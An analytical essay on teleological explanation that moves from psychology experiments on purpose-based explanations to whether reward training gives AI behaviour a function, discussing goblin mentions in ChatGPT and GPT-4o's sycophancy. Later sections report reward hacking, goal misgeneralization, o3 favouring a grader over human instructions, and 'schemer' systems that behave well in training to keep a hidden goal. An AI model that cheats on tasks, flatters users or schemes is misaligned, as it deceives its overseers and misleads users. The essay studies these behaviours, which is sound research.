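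Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) then tested physicists, chemists and geologists from leading American universities. Boston University's *The Religious Brain* (2012) gives their number as 80. Some had 3.2 seconds for each statement and others had no time limit. The scientists accepted fewer unsound functional explanations than undergraduates or people their own age from the local community, who accepted 47% on average. But the scientists too accepted more of these explanations under time pressure, while staying accurate on the control statements.

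A physicist knows that the sun's heat comes from nuclear fusion, which does not depend on what living things need, so misinformation about the sun is unlikely to explain why she accepts the statement about warmth. Kelemen and colleagues think that she has a tacit tendency to see purposes in nature, which education masks but does not remove. Roberts, Handley and Polito describe the inference behind this view in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* A time limit leaves people little chance to reflect, so if they accept more statements under one, researchers take this as evidence of what they implicitly believe.

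A physicist who accepts that the sun exists in order to do something may not have had time to check its causal history. De Smedt and De Cruz borrow a comparison from Kant, who said that the rising moon looks larger even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. In the same way, the explanation might seem right to the physicist without her believing, even tacitly, that anyone designed the sun.

A follow-up study gives some support to this reading. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that humanities academics also accepted more functional explanations when answering quickly, and that overall they accepted no more than physical scientists did. If people were judging by their beliefs about particular histories, the scientists should have done better on statements about the sun and the earth. Finding no difference doesn't prove there is none, but it suggests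 that specialist knowledge was not what limited acceptance.

Religious upbringing probably does not fully explain this acceptance either. Rottman (2017) tested adults in China, where religious belief is less common than in the United States. De Smedt and De Cruz report that these participants also accepted, for example, that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet radiation, and that they accepted such statements more often under time pressure.

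The choice of control statements limits what these experiments can show. Anyone can reject "Animals grow ears because they need to smell things" without thinking about how ears came about, since animals don't smell with their ears. The unsound explanations of nature, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life, connect two true claims, and only the "because" is wrong. A hurried reader who checked only whether the thing has the stated effect would get the control statement right and the statement about the sun wrong. She would seem especially prone to accept explanations based on purpose, when she had only skipped the question of what caused what.

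Better controls would reverse a true causal relationship without mentioning a purpose, as in "lightning flashes because thunder rumbles". If people under time pressure accepted these statements as readily as the functional ones, the experiments would be evidence that people are generally careless about the direction of causes.

There is also some doubt about whether haste affects functional explanations in particular. Liquin and Lombrozo gave participants either 4.2 seconds per statement or unlimited time. The time limit raised the odds of accepting an unsound functional explanation by about two thirds, consistent with earlier studies. But errors on control statements also doubled, from 10% to 20%, and the effect of the time limit did not differ significantly between the two types of statement.

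Liquin and Lombrozo recruited people online, gave them less practice and allowed them no breaks, any of which might have made them careless. However, Kelemen and colleagues excluded everyone who got fewer than 80% of the control statements right. This removed the people whose general accuracy suffered most from the time limit, so it could have made the effect of haste look more selective than it was.

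### When people lack the knowledge

Alzheimer's disease damages memory, including general knowledge about the world. If knowing how rain forms stops adults from accepting that it exists for plants, patients who have lost that knowledge should start to accept such explanations again.

In *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006) compared 17 Alzheimer's patients with 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. Each person answered ten "why" questions by choosing between a functional and a mechanistic explanation. Four questions were about things such as cars and eyes, for which functional explanations are usually acceptable, and six were about things such as trees and mountains, for which they are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist* describes one of the choices, which was whether rain exists because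 water condenses into droplets in clouds or so that there will be water to drink.

The patients chose more functional explanations than the other groups did, especially for the six questions where such explanations are unsound. They chose the functional explanations of cars and eyes more often than chance, so they were not guessing on every question. But they could still have been guessing about the mountains. Someone who no longer knows how mountains form and picks at random will choose the functional answer half the time, far more often than a healthy adult would. Lombrozo and Zaitchik therefore allowed that the patients might have been ambivalent.

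Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007), in *Inferring design*, a fuller study that includes some of the same data, concluded that patients systematically prefer functional explanations. Guessing alone would not produce this pattern. It suggests that adults ordinarily reject the functional explanation of rain because of something they have learned, and that without this knowledge, rain's usefulness is enough for them to accept it.

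It is harder to say what the patients were doing instead. They may have been unable to recall any history and chosen the answer they could still understand, since anyone who drinks water knows what rain is good for. Or they may have inferred a designer, as the paper's title suggests. Alzheimer's disease also impairs attention and makes complicated sentences harder to follow, and mechanistic answers are often more complicated. A useful control would have patients choose between a simple mechanistic explanation and an elaborate functional one.

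Some healthy adults never learned the causal history of natural objects. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Roma adults in Romania, some of whom had spent little time at school. One question was whether sand is grainy because bits of shell broke up and got mixed in, or so that the wind won't scatter it. De Smedt and De Cruz report that people with more schooling were less inclined to choose the functional answer for non-living natural objects. So growing up is not enough to end the preference for functional answers. Schooling could end it by teaching people how sand forms, or by teaching them which kind of answer a questioner wants.

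### Using form as a clue to history

Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people who don't know a thing's history can still judge functional explanations correctly most of the time by considering how well the thing's form suits the effect. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, has a very long, thin middle finger, which it uses to pull grubs out of wood. The finger suits the job too well to be a coincidence, so it is reasonable to guess that catching grubs helped to make it long. Such guesses can be wrong. Noses suit spectacles, but only because people made spectacles to fit noses. Earthworms' tunnels let air into the soil, but worms dig them to find food and avoid the sun. On this proposal, knowing the real history can lead people to reject a functional explanation even when the form suits the effect.

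If a match between form and function is persuasive on its own, people who know the function should care less about the mechanism. In one experiment, participants compared two explanations of animals' features, one of which gave more detail about how a gene produces the feature. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers meant a preference for the more detailed explanation, the average was 0.92. When both explanations also mentioned what the feature was good for, the average fell to 0.02. Because participants were to assume that everything they read was true, the experiment shows that mentioning a function reduces people's preference for detail, but it does not show that people overlook a causal history in which the function played no part.

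Lombrozo and Carey's stories are better evidence on that point. Large caves are equally suited to producing echoes in every version, yet few students accepted the functional answer when Sally had enlarged the caves by mistake. Knowing the causal history can therefore lead people to reject a functional explanation even when the object suits the function well.

Liquin and Lombrozo also had people rate, from 1 to 7, how well form and function matched in the unsound explanations that they had judged with or without a time limit. Each extra point doubled the odds that someone had accepted an explanation when there was no limit, and multiplied them by about 1.6 when there was one. If people noticed the match first and checked it against history when they had time, the match should have mattered more to those in a hurry. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that hasty answers are noisier, which would weaken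 any relationship. People with plenty of time may also have often had no history to check, for example because they had never learned how the ozone layer formed.

The proposal is about explanations. A good match may matter less when people say only what a thing is for, since Joo and colleagues found that match had no significant effect on purpose attribution.

### Relations instead of origins

In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that someone who accepts "rainclouds give animals water" as a reason for rainclouds may be describing how living things depend on one another and on their surroundings. From an animal's point of view, clouds are for rain and trees are for shelter, whether or not anybody designed them. If this is what she means, she is not talking about causes, so she has not made the mistake about causes that we have assumed so far.

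ojalehto and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that children and people without Western schooling confuse nature with artifacts. Infants already distinguish animate beings from artifacts, so it would be odd if schoolchildren could not. Many Indigenous people also know far more about their environment than most Western-educated adults, so they seem unlikely to be the ones who misunderstand it. The Menominee of Wisconsin may remark that porcupines kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting light reach the ground. A researcher who heard only the second half might count it as an unsound functional explanation. ojalehto and colleagues think Western schooling teaches children to consider each thing by itself. That would explain the effect of schooling among the Roma without assuming that the unschooled adults had false beliefs about sand.

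Their view predicts that people will readily give one thing several purposes, depending on whose point of view they take, whether or not they believe in a designer. Preschool children who explained why birds go up in trees mentioned nests, insects to eat and the company of other birds. This is weak support, because birds do pursue goals, and those answers are good explanations of what they do. Asking about rocks or clouds, which have no goals, would be a harder test.

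The objection is most plausible for statements that something is "for" an effect. It is less plausible when people must choose why something exists and pick "so that animals have water" over a physical cause, although they may still find the relationship more interesting to mention. The counterfactual question that Lombrozo and Carey asked about the gophers would help here, because someone who is describing a relationship should readily agree that clouds would still form if no animal needed water.

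In one example, ojalehto and colleagues ask whether pine trees grow in the mountains of California because they are homes for birds. Jays and other birds that live in the pines eat harmful insects and spread the seeds, and where the birds have left, the pines do badly. Today's pines are therefore there partly because earlier pines gave homes to birds. This meets both of Wright's conditions, so a person who accepts the explanation could be describing both a relationship and a causal history. A researcher who marks that answer as a mistake may not know how the birds help the pines.

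### What students of evolution get wrong

The same caution applies in biology lessons, where teachers often treat any talk of purpose as a misconception. Kampourakis argued against this in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*. A sound explanation by natural selection is itself functional, so whether a student who talks of purpose is mistaken depends on the causal history they have in mind.

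Suppose two students write that the beetles in a brown habitat are brown in order to hide from birds. One has natural selection in mind, while the other thinks the beetles changed because they needed to. A teacher who grades them on the phrase "in order to" will either penalise the first student for a sound explanation or miss the second student's error. Kampourakis recommends that researchers stop counting functional explanations and find out which causal histories people have in mind when they give them.

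Liquin and Lombrozo cite work by Barnes and colleagues that fits Kampourakis's argument, though it seems to count against it. Students with a stronger preference for functional explanations understood natural selection less well after studying it. This preference was a tendency to believe that natural phenomena are directed towards goals, which is the kind of false history that Kampourakis blames.

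His advice assumes that the student has a causal history in mind when she answers. Some students may write that the beetles are brown in order to hide only because they know that brown beetles are hard to see on brown ground. If a teacher asks such a student how the beetles became brown, the student may think about it for the first time, and may well make up the answer that they needed to.

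## Does training by reward give behaviour the right kind of causal history?

Biologists usually have to reconstruct how a trait arose, but engineers who train an AI system by reward can record what the system did, how each attempt scored and how the scores changed the system. These records make it easier to check whether one of the system's habits meets Wright's two conditions: that the habit is there because of some effect, and that the effect is a consequence of the habit.

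Lombrozo and Carey give operant conditioning, in which an animal comes to repeat behaviour that has had good results, as an example of learning that meets these conditions. A rat presses a lever by chance, food drops into its cage, and the rat begins to press more often. It presses today partly because pressing produced food yesterday. The rat doesn't have to understand the lever, and nobody has to intend the result.

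### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machines. A system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely.

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers have it write several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A person may score the answers, or a program may test them if they contain code. Often a second model, called a reward model, scores them by imitating human ratings. A training algorithm then slightly changes the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

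The model's scores usually aren't part of its input, and they affect it only by changing its weights. A rat trained to press a lever for food will eventually stop if the food stops coming, but a model whose weights no longer change keeps its trained behaviour after the scoring ends.

### Why a model might write lists

Suppose a model can answer with a list or in prose. It writes a list with probability p = 1/(1+exp(−t)), where t is a number that training can adjust. When t is 0, p is 0.50, and raising t brings p closer to 1. Raters give lists a reward of 1 and prose a reward of 0 because lists are easier to skim.

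After each answer, a standard learning rule changes t to make that kind of answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. With a step size of 1, a list raises t by (1−p) times its reward, and a prose answer lowers t by p times its reward. At the start, each list raises t by 0.5 and each prose answer leaves t unchanged. Half the answers are lists at that point, so the average change is 0.25. In general, the expected change in t is p(1−p) times the difference between the two rewards.

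If t changes by the expected amount each time, lists spread like this:

| Steps of training | t | Probability of a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.87 |

If lists had been no easier to skim, the raters would have rewarded both kinds of answer equally, so the expected change would have been zero and p would have stayed at 0.50. Lists are therefore common because they are easy to skim, and they do make answers easy to skim. Even though the model has no representation of skimming, this meets both of Wright's conditions.

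The calculation uses averages, and a single run of training can depart from them. Suppose raters give every answer a reward of 1. If the first answer happens to be a list, p rises to 0.62, and if it happens to be prose, p falls to 0.38. After many such steps a model might write mostly lists by luck, much as a gene can become common through genetic drift. Its habit would look the same as the one above and would have earned just as much reward per answer, but the fact that lists are easy to skim would not explain why it exists. Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, which removes this kind of drift in this example. To show that a behaviour exists because of what it does, we therefore need to know that it earned more reward than the alternatives, not just that it earned reward.

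### A phrase that spreads with the lists

Now suppose the model includes the phrase "here's a quick breakdown" in 80% of its lists and 10% of its prose answers. The raters ignore the phrase, but as lists rise from 50% to 87% of answers, the share of answers containing the phrase rises from 45% to 71%.

The phrase spread because the answers containing it were easy to skim, but the lists made them easy to skim. The phrase therefore doesn't exist in order to have that effect. It doesn't exist in order to sound friendly either, because although it may well sound friendly, training didn't reward that. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property, which causes things to be chosen, from selection *of* the things that have it. Here, training selected for ease of skimming, and the phrase was among the things selected.

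This verdict depends on whether the phrase comes before the list. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word affects what comes next, so a phrase that comes first may make the model more likely to continue with a list. The phrase would then lead to reward by leading to lists, and training would strengthen it for that reason. It would have a consequence etiology even though no rater cared about it.

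In both stories, 89% of the early answers with the phrase are lists, compared with 18% of those without it, so no one could tell from a record of the model's answers which story is true. To find out, an engineer would have to intervene, for instance by preventing the model from writing the phrase and checking whether it writes fewer lists.

### Does adjusting one network count as selection?

A single network that changes during training does not obviously contain copies of anything, so its behaviour may fail Millikan's test for having a function.

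Justin Garson's looser test is more promising. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), he holds that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population. Retention is enough, so nothing has to reproduce. For example, connections between brain cells may compete during learning, and some last while others wither. Hard pebbles on a beach also outlast soft ones, but not at their expense, so the pebbles don't count as a population and Garson need not say that hardness has a function.

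The model's two habits do compete, because making lists more probable makes prose less probable. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also cites a proof that one model of reinforcement learning, when its steps become very small, follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types in a population become more or less common. With two types, the share p of one type changes at a rate of p(1−p) times its fitness advantage. The rule in the list example doesn't match this exactly. For small steps, it changes the probability of lists, p, at a rate proportional to the square of p(1−p), so a rare habit takes longer to spread. But the better-rewarded habit still gains at the expense of the other.

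But a shared equation can't settle the question. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* adds that other researchers have linked the same principle to Bayesian inference, in which hypotheses become more or less probable as evidence comes in. Few people would say that a forecaster who becomes more confident of rain has a population of weather hypotheses, each with a function.

The main objection is that training changes the weights of a single network rather than keeping some networks and discarding others. The "list habit" and the "prose habit" in the example are two descriptions of the same number, t, unlike connections in a brain, which are separate objects that a scientist can count. In a real network, the same weights can contribute to many habits. It is not clear that such habits can be members of a population in Garson's sense.

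*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers another objection, which concerns gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network. Gradient descent calculates which small change to the weights would most improve the result and then makes that change, whereas natural selection works on variations that arise regardless of whether they help. The paper replies that selective breeding also controls variation. This reply helps only a little, because a breeder chooses which dogs will mate but still has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent calculates the improvement directly.

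Reinforcement learning is closer to selection than other uses of gradient descent are, because the model first produces varied answers, which are then scored. The model can't receive reward for something it never tries. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris say they think many current models finish training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never happened to try them.

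Whether reward-shaped behaviour has a function on Garson's theory therefore depends on how strictly one reads "population", and there is a strong case that a single network's behaviour has none. Wright's conditions don't require a population. They depend on what would have happened if the effect had been different, which we can work out for the list example whether or not training counts as selection.

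### The goblins in ChatGPT

Lists that help readers are a harmless result of training by reward. Developers worry more about *reward hacking*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines this as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not what the developers intended. In an early example, a boat in a video game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

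People also use the term for cheating by a finished model, which may have a different history. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test, but that figure doesn't show whether cheating had earned reward in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests that developers could make a model more likely to game its tasks just by training it to be eager to satisfy people, in conversations where there is nothing to game, and such cheating would be a side effect, like the stock phrase.

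To show that a behaviour has a consequence etiology, we need evidence about the training. OpenAI published such evidence in April 2026, in a post called *Where the goblins came from*. ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which the company traced to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to favour answers in the right style. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar answers that did not.

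The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so these mentions were roughly 80 times as common per response in the Nerdy personality as elsewhere.

Mentioning goblins meets Wright's conditions. It raised an answer's score compared with otherwise similar answers, and the model came to do it often for that reason. The comparison matters because the goblins might instead have spread as "here's a quick breakdown" did, by appearing in answers that scored well for other reasons.

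The goblins in the answers do not have a design etiology. OpenAI wanted a nerdy style and set up the reward to get it, but nobody there put goblins into the answers to make them sound nerdy. The company discovered the connection only when it investigated.

It is harder to say why answers that mentioned goblins scored higher. The reward model may have favoured playful answers, which goblins helped to produce. In that case OpenAI wanted the effect that was rewarded, and only the means was unexpected. Or the reward model may have responded to the words themselves, however tiresome the joke had become. One could test between these explanations by scoring equally playful answers that mention no creatures.

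The habit then spread to other personalities. OpenAI attributes this to having reused some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which taught models to imitate them. This gives the goblin habit a line of copies of the kind Millikan requires, which the list habit lacks. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward for goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and goblins became more common again in that model, which never had the Nerdy personality.

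If GPT-5.5 picked up its habit of mentioning goblins only by imitating old answers, the habit's history is partly reward and partly copying. On Godfrey-Smith's view, function depends on recent selection, so a habit that survived only through copying would be like an organ that no longer does anything for the animal.

### What "in order to" can mean

OpenAI's wish for a nerdy style and the higher scores that goblins received are both possible answers to the question of what the goblins are there to do. With reward-shaped behaviour, "in order to" may refer to four different things:

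- the effect that earned the reward
- the reward itself
- what the developers wanted
- what the system now represents as a goal

They can all differ from one another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), for example, describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

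By Wright's test, the agent runs right in order to reach the coin. Running right led to the coin, and the agent acquired the habit because reaching the coin was rewarded. Reaching the end of the level was not itself rewarded, so it is a by-product.

But someone who took the same sentence to describe the agent's goal would expect it to turn back for the coin, and it often didn't. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same rewards as one that headed for the far end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became less common.

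The table compares CoinRun with the example of the lists.

| Possible meaning of "in order to" | The lists | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that earned reward | Answers are easy to skim | The agent reaches the coin |
| Reward | A score of 1 | Points for the coin |
| What the developers wanted | Useful answers | An agent that collects coins |
| What the system represents as a goal | Nothing (the habit is a single number) | Uncertain, but its behaviour fits the far end better than the coin |

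The bottom row is the one that matters for prediction, but the history of rewards is least useful for settling it. The list model has no goal, yet its habit has as good a consequence etiology as the agent's. So a consequence etiology isn't evidence that a system has a goal, let alone a particular goal.

### Does a trained system seek reward?

A system trained by reward need not end up with reward as its goal. By Wright's test, the model does write lists in order to get reward, since lists got reward and are common because they did. In the same sense, animals have eyes in order to leave more offspring, but that does not mean that an animal looking for food has offspring in mind.

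Alex Turner makes this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that the usual training methods would not generally produce such systems, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, it is processing information about rubbish and bins, and the button strengthens those computations. The robot might later work out that the button changes its behaviour. On Turner's view, that would give it no reason to seize the button, because its training has not strengthened any computations aimed at getting the button pressed.

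Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that aim at reward. He points out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most human desires are for other things. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that want reward. CoinRun illustrates this problem.

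The argument works against the claim that reward must become the goal, but it can't show that reward won't. Unlike Turner's robot, which starts out knowing nothing about reward, a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, since training could strengthen existing computations about reward. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce reward-seeking. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead the company's model, Claude, gradually into tampering with its own reward. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

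Later evidence is less reassuring. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then tested it where human instructions conflicted with the grader. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. This doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimizer, because it might have learned to treat the grader's preferences as the best guide to what a task requires, without caring about the score. But if training had strengthened only the habit of doing what people ask, we would expect o3 to follow the instructions.

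### Predicting goals from what training selects

Even if the history of rewards does not determine a system's goal, it may narrow down the possibilities. Mallen and Shlegeris start from the principle that we should expect AI systems to have internal patterns that cause behaviour that gets those patterns selected. This principle is close to Wright's formula, but while Wright asks which effects of an existing thing explain why it exists, Mallen and Shlegeris forecast what kinds of system could result from training that rewards certain effects.

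Their example is a system that writes computer code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Several different motivations would lead it to earn the highest possible reward. The system might want reward, or something closely tied to it. It might have a mix of narrower drives, such as passing tests whenever there are tests to pass. Or it might be what they call a schemer, which has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it with that goal intact.

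A schemer's good behaviour would have two functional explanations. Like the lists, it would have become common because it earned reward. The system would also be behaving well because it foresaw the result, as the cotton speculator sold because he expected to be safer. The second explanation could be true even if the reward had not yet changed anything.

The different motivations could produce the same behaviour during training and very different behaviour afterwards. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this to reward hacking, where two systems' cheating may look the same but have different causes. A system that cheats because it wants reward may look for new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats because of several narrow habits is less likely to come up with a strategy unlike anything in its training. AI 2027's *AI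 Goals Forecast* treats both reward and things merely correlated with it as goals that a future system might acquire.

Mallen and Shlegeris think the motivation a system develops depends not only on rewards but also on what it learned from text before reinforcement learning, and on the tests developers use to decide whether to release it or train it again. According to the follow-up post, the original model left out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which might be the most important influence of all.

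They do propose a way to tell some of the motivations apart. Developers could credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system motivated by reward should accept, even though this reveals its motivation to the developers, while one motivated to keep its influence should refuse. Like moving the coin, the offer separates goals that had always led to the same behaviour.

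Experiments with inoculation prompting suggest that the same rewarded behaviour can also leave a system with different dispositions. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Rogero explains that trainers can reduce this by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats and earns reward for it, but it is now following instructions. With or without the permission, it is equally true that the model cheats because cheating earned high scores, but the models go on to behave differently. Researchers don't yet understand well why the method works, and it does not always prevent the problem.

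## How are people likely to explain what a reward-trained system does?

Suppose a chatbot ends most of its answers with a question, and these questions keep people talking. If someone asks why it does this, one possible answer is "Because the questions keep people talking". Lombrozo and Carey's results suggest that whether people accept this answer will depend on how they think the habit arose.

Perhaps the developers wanted longer conversations and rewarded the chatbot for ending its answers with questions to get them. Perhaps they rewarded a friendly tone, and friendly answers happened to end with questions, in which case the longer conversations are a by-product. Or perhaps users gave longer conversations better ratings, and the developers trained the chatbot on those ratings without knowing what users liked.

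The table gives a prediction for each history, next to the acceptance rate for the most similar stories in Lombrozo and Carey's experiments.

| What people believe about the habit | Most similar stories | Acceptance of the functional answer | Prediction for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers sought the effect | Design | 86% | High |
| The habit is a by-product | Accident | 17% | Low |
| Users' approval selected the habit, but nobody knew why they approved | One NICE story | 50% to 72% | Middling |
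| The same, and training routinely works this way | Three NICE stories | 81% | Higher than for a single case |
| They know nothing about its history | None | No rate | Depends on how well the habit seems to suit the effect |

Nobody has tested these predictions. The percentages only suggest the likely order, because they come from small groups, mostly students, judging things like caves, claws and hats. The fourth prediction is the least secure, because the rise in Experiment 4 was barely significant and people who want to know the maker's reason may not care how often training works this way.

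Closing questions are obviously good at keeping a conversation going, so people who know nothing about the training will probably accept that the system asks these questions for that purpose, even if the habit is a by-product.

### What do people believe about training?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI systems learn to write. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the answers and found that 39% thought the systems had read huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

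None of the answers Mishra reports mentions reward, so we can't learn from the survey how many people know about it. Even the answer he counts as correct, about reading text, covers only the first stage of training.

People who are wrong about training may still follow Wright's rule. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the chatbot's rules believes its closing questions were designed, presumably for a reason. She should accept the functional answer about as readily as students accepted it for the design stories. Someone who thinks the chatbot only absorbed text might say it picked up closing questions from human writers, and reject the functional answer.

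Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct these beliefs. Only 28% of the whole sample knew that a chatbot answers by guessing which words should come next, and regular users did no better (27%). The most common belief, held by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Even people who know how a company trained a model may be unable to tell which row of the table a behaviour belongs in. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

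OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

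At least three causal histories fit this account. In the first, flattering answers got more thumbs-up ratings, so training made flattery more common. In that case the flattery has a consequence etiology, and by Wright's rule it is sound to say that GPT-4o flattered people because flattery pleases them.

In the second, flattery was a by-product of something else that training rewarded. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests this when it says that desirable qualities such as trying to be supportive "can have unintended side effects". If supportive answers earned the reward and flattery merely came with them, people's enjoyment of flattery does not explain why the system flattered them.

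The third possibility is that the tendency was there before the update. A signal can only suppress sycophancy that already exists. Weakening the signal would have let the sycophancy show, and we would have to look at earlier training to find out where it came from.

OpenAI describes its assessment as early and does not say how much each change contributed. Engineers could learn more by training the model again without the thumbs signal. They could also score pairs of answers that differ only in how flattering they are, much like the comparison that revealed the reward for goblins.

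### Is OpenAI like a shopkeeper?

If users' approval did select the flattery, the case resembles the NICE story about Carl, who makes glow-in-the-dark hats because bright hats sell but doesn't know why joggers want them. A thumbs-up is like a sale because it records that someone liked an answer but not why. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using such data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

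Carl decides to make his hats glow, but nobody at OpenAI decided that GPT-4o should flatter people. The company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. In the NICE stories of Experiment 1, 92% of students accepted that the seller had wanted the feature. If people believe OpenAI's account, far fewer of them should accept that the company wanted the flattery.

This difference could also lower acceptance of the functional answer. Experiment 1 left open whether people accepted that answer more often in the NICE stories than in the accident stories because of the effect's causal role or because the change was deliberate. If approval selected GPT-4o's flattery, the flattery's effect on users had a causal role, but nobody made the change deliberately. People who follow Wright's rule should still accept that the model flattered users because flattery pleases them. If people accept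 such answers only when the change is deliberate, acceptance should fall towards the 17% for accidents.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was more like Carl's decision. The company first tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. Here people did choose a popular product without quite knowing what made it popular. Their choice explains why ChatGPT flattered so many people in late April, but not how the model came to flatter.

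Carl also has no idea why his hats sell, while OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its pre-release tests. Someone who learns this may conclude that the company allowed the flattery without seeking it. None of Lombrozo and Carey's stories includes a seller who only partly knows why a product sells.

Finally, Carl's hats help joggers, but flattery can please people while harming them. Wright's conditions don't require that anyone benefit, but ordinary people might still look for someone who gains from the flattery and conclude that it is the company.

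For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people about pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In one pair, adapted from a real incident, a user has stopped taking medication and the manipulative reply praises the decision. One participant explained the praise by its purpose, saying that the chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". Another found the praise heart-warming.

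The first participant gave a functional explanation, but named engagement as the effect. In OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, the new reward came from approval. Engagement could have mattered only indirectly, for instance because the company looked at usage patterns when it tried the model on users. The participant may have inferred a purpose from how well praise suits the aim of keeping people online, or from a general belief about what technology companies want. The interviewers had also asked whether either reply felt manipulative, which encourages people to look for a motive. Even so, only half of the participants recognised a different scenario, about excessive flattery, as manipulative when they discussed it.

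### How people explain self-driving cars

The most detailed experiment on how people explain an AI system's behaviour is about autonomous vehicles. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic, with each person watching seven of 14 scenes. In one scene, a blue car turns right at a corner and stops for pedestrians.

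The researchers told participants where the blue car was going and asked them to write four things:

- a description of what the car did
- why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
- how the situation had influenced it
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently

For half the participants, the instructions called it a "self-driving car". For the rest it was simply a "car".

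Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. They preferred the functional and mechanistic explanations to those about what would have changed the car's behaviour. Both advantages were small and almost equal (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10), so people did not prefer functional explanations to mechanistic ones.

The more people thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it, whichever question had prompted it. No other feature the researchers measured predicted these ratings as well. This result calls for some caution because the same people made both judgments, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything.

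People also mentioned purposes when nobody had asked for them. Gyevnar and colleagues found phrases such as "in order to" and "wait to" in 138 of 361 plain descriptions (38%). Their list was broad and included "have to", which doesn't always express a purpose.

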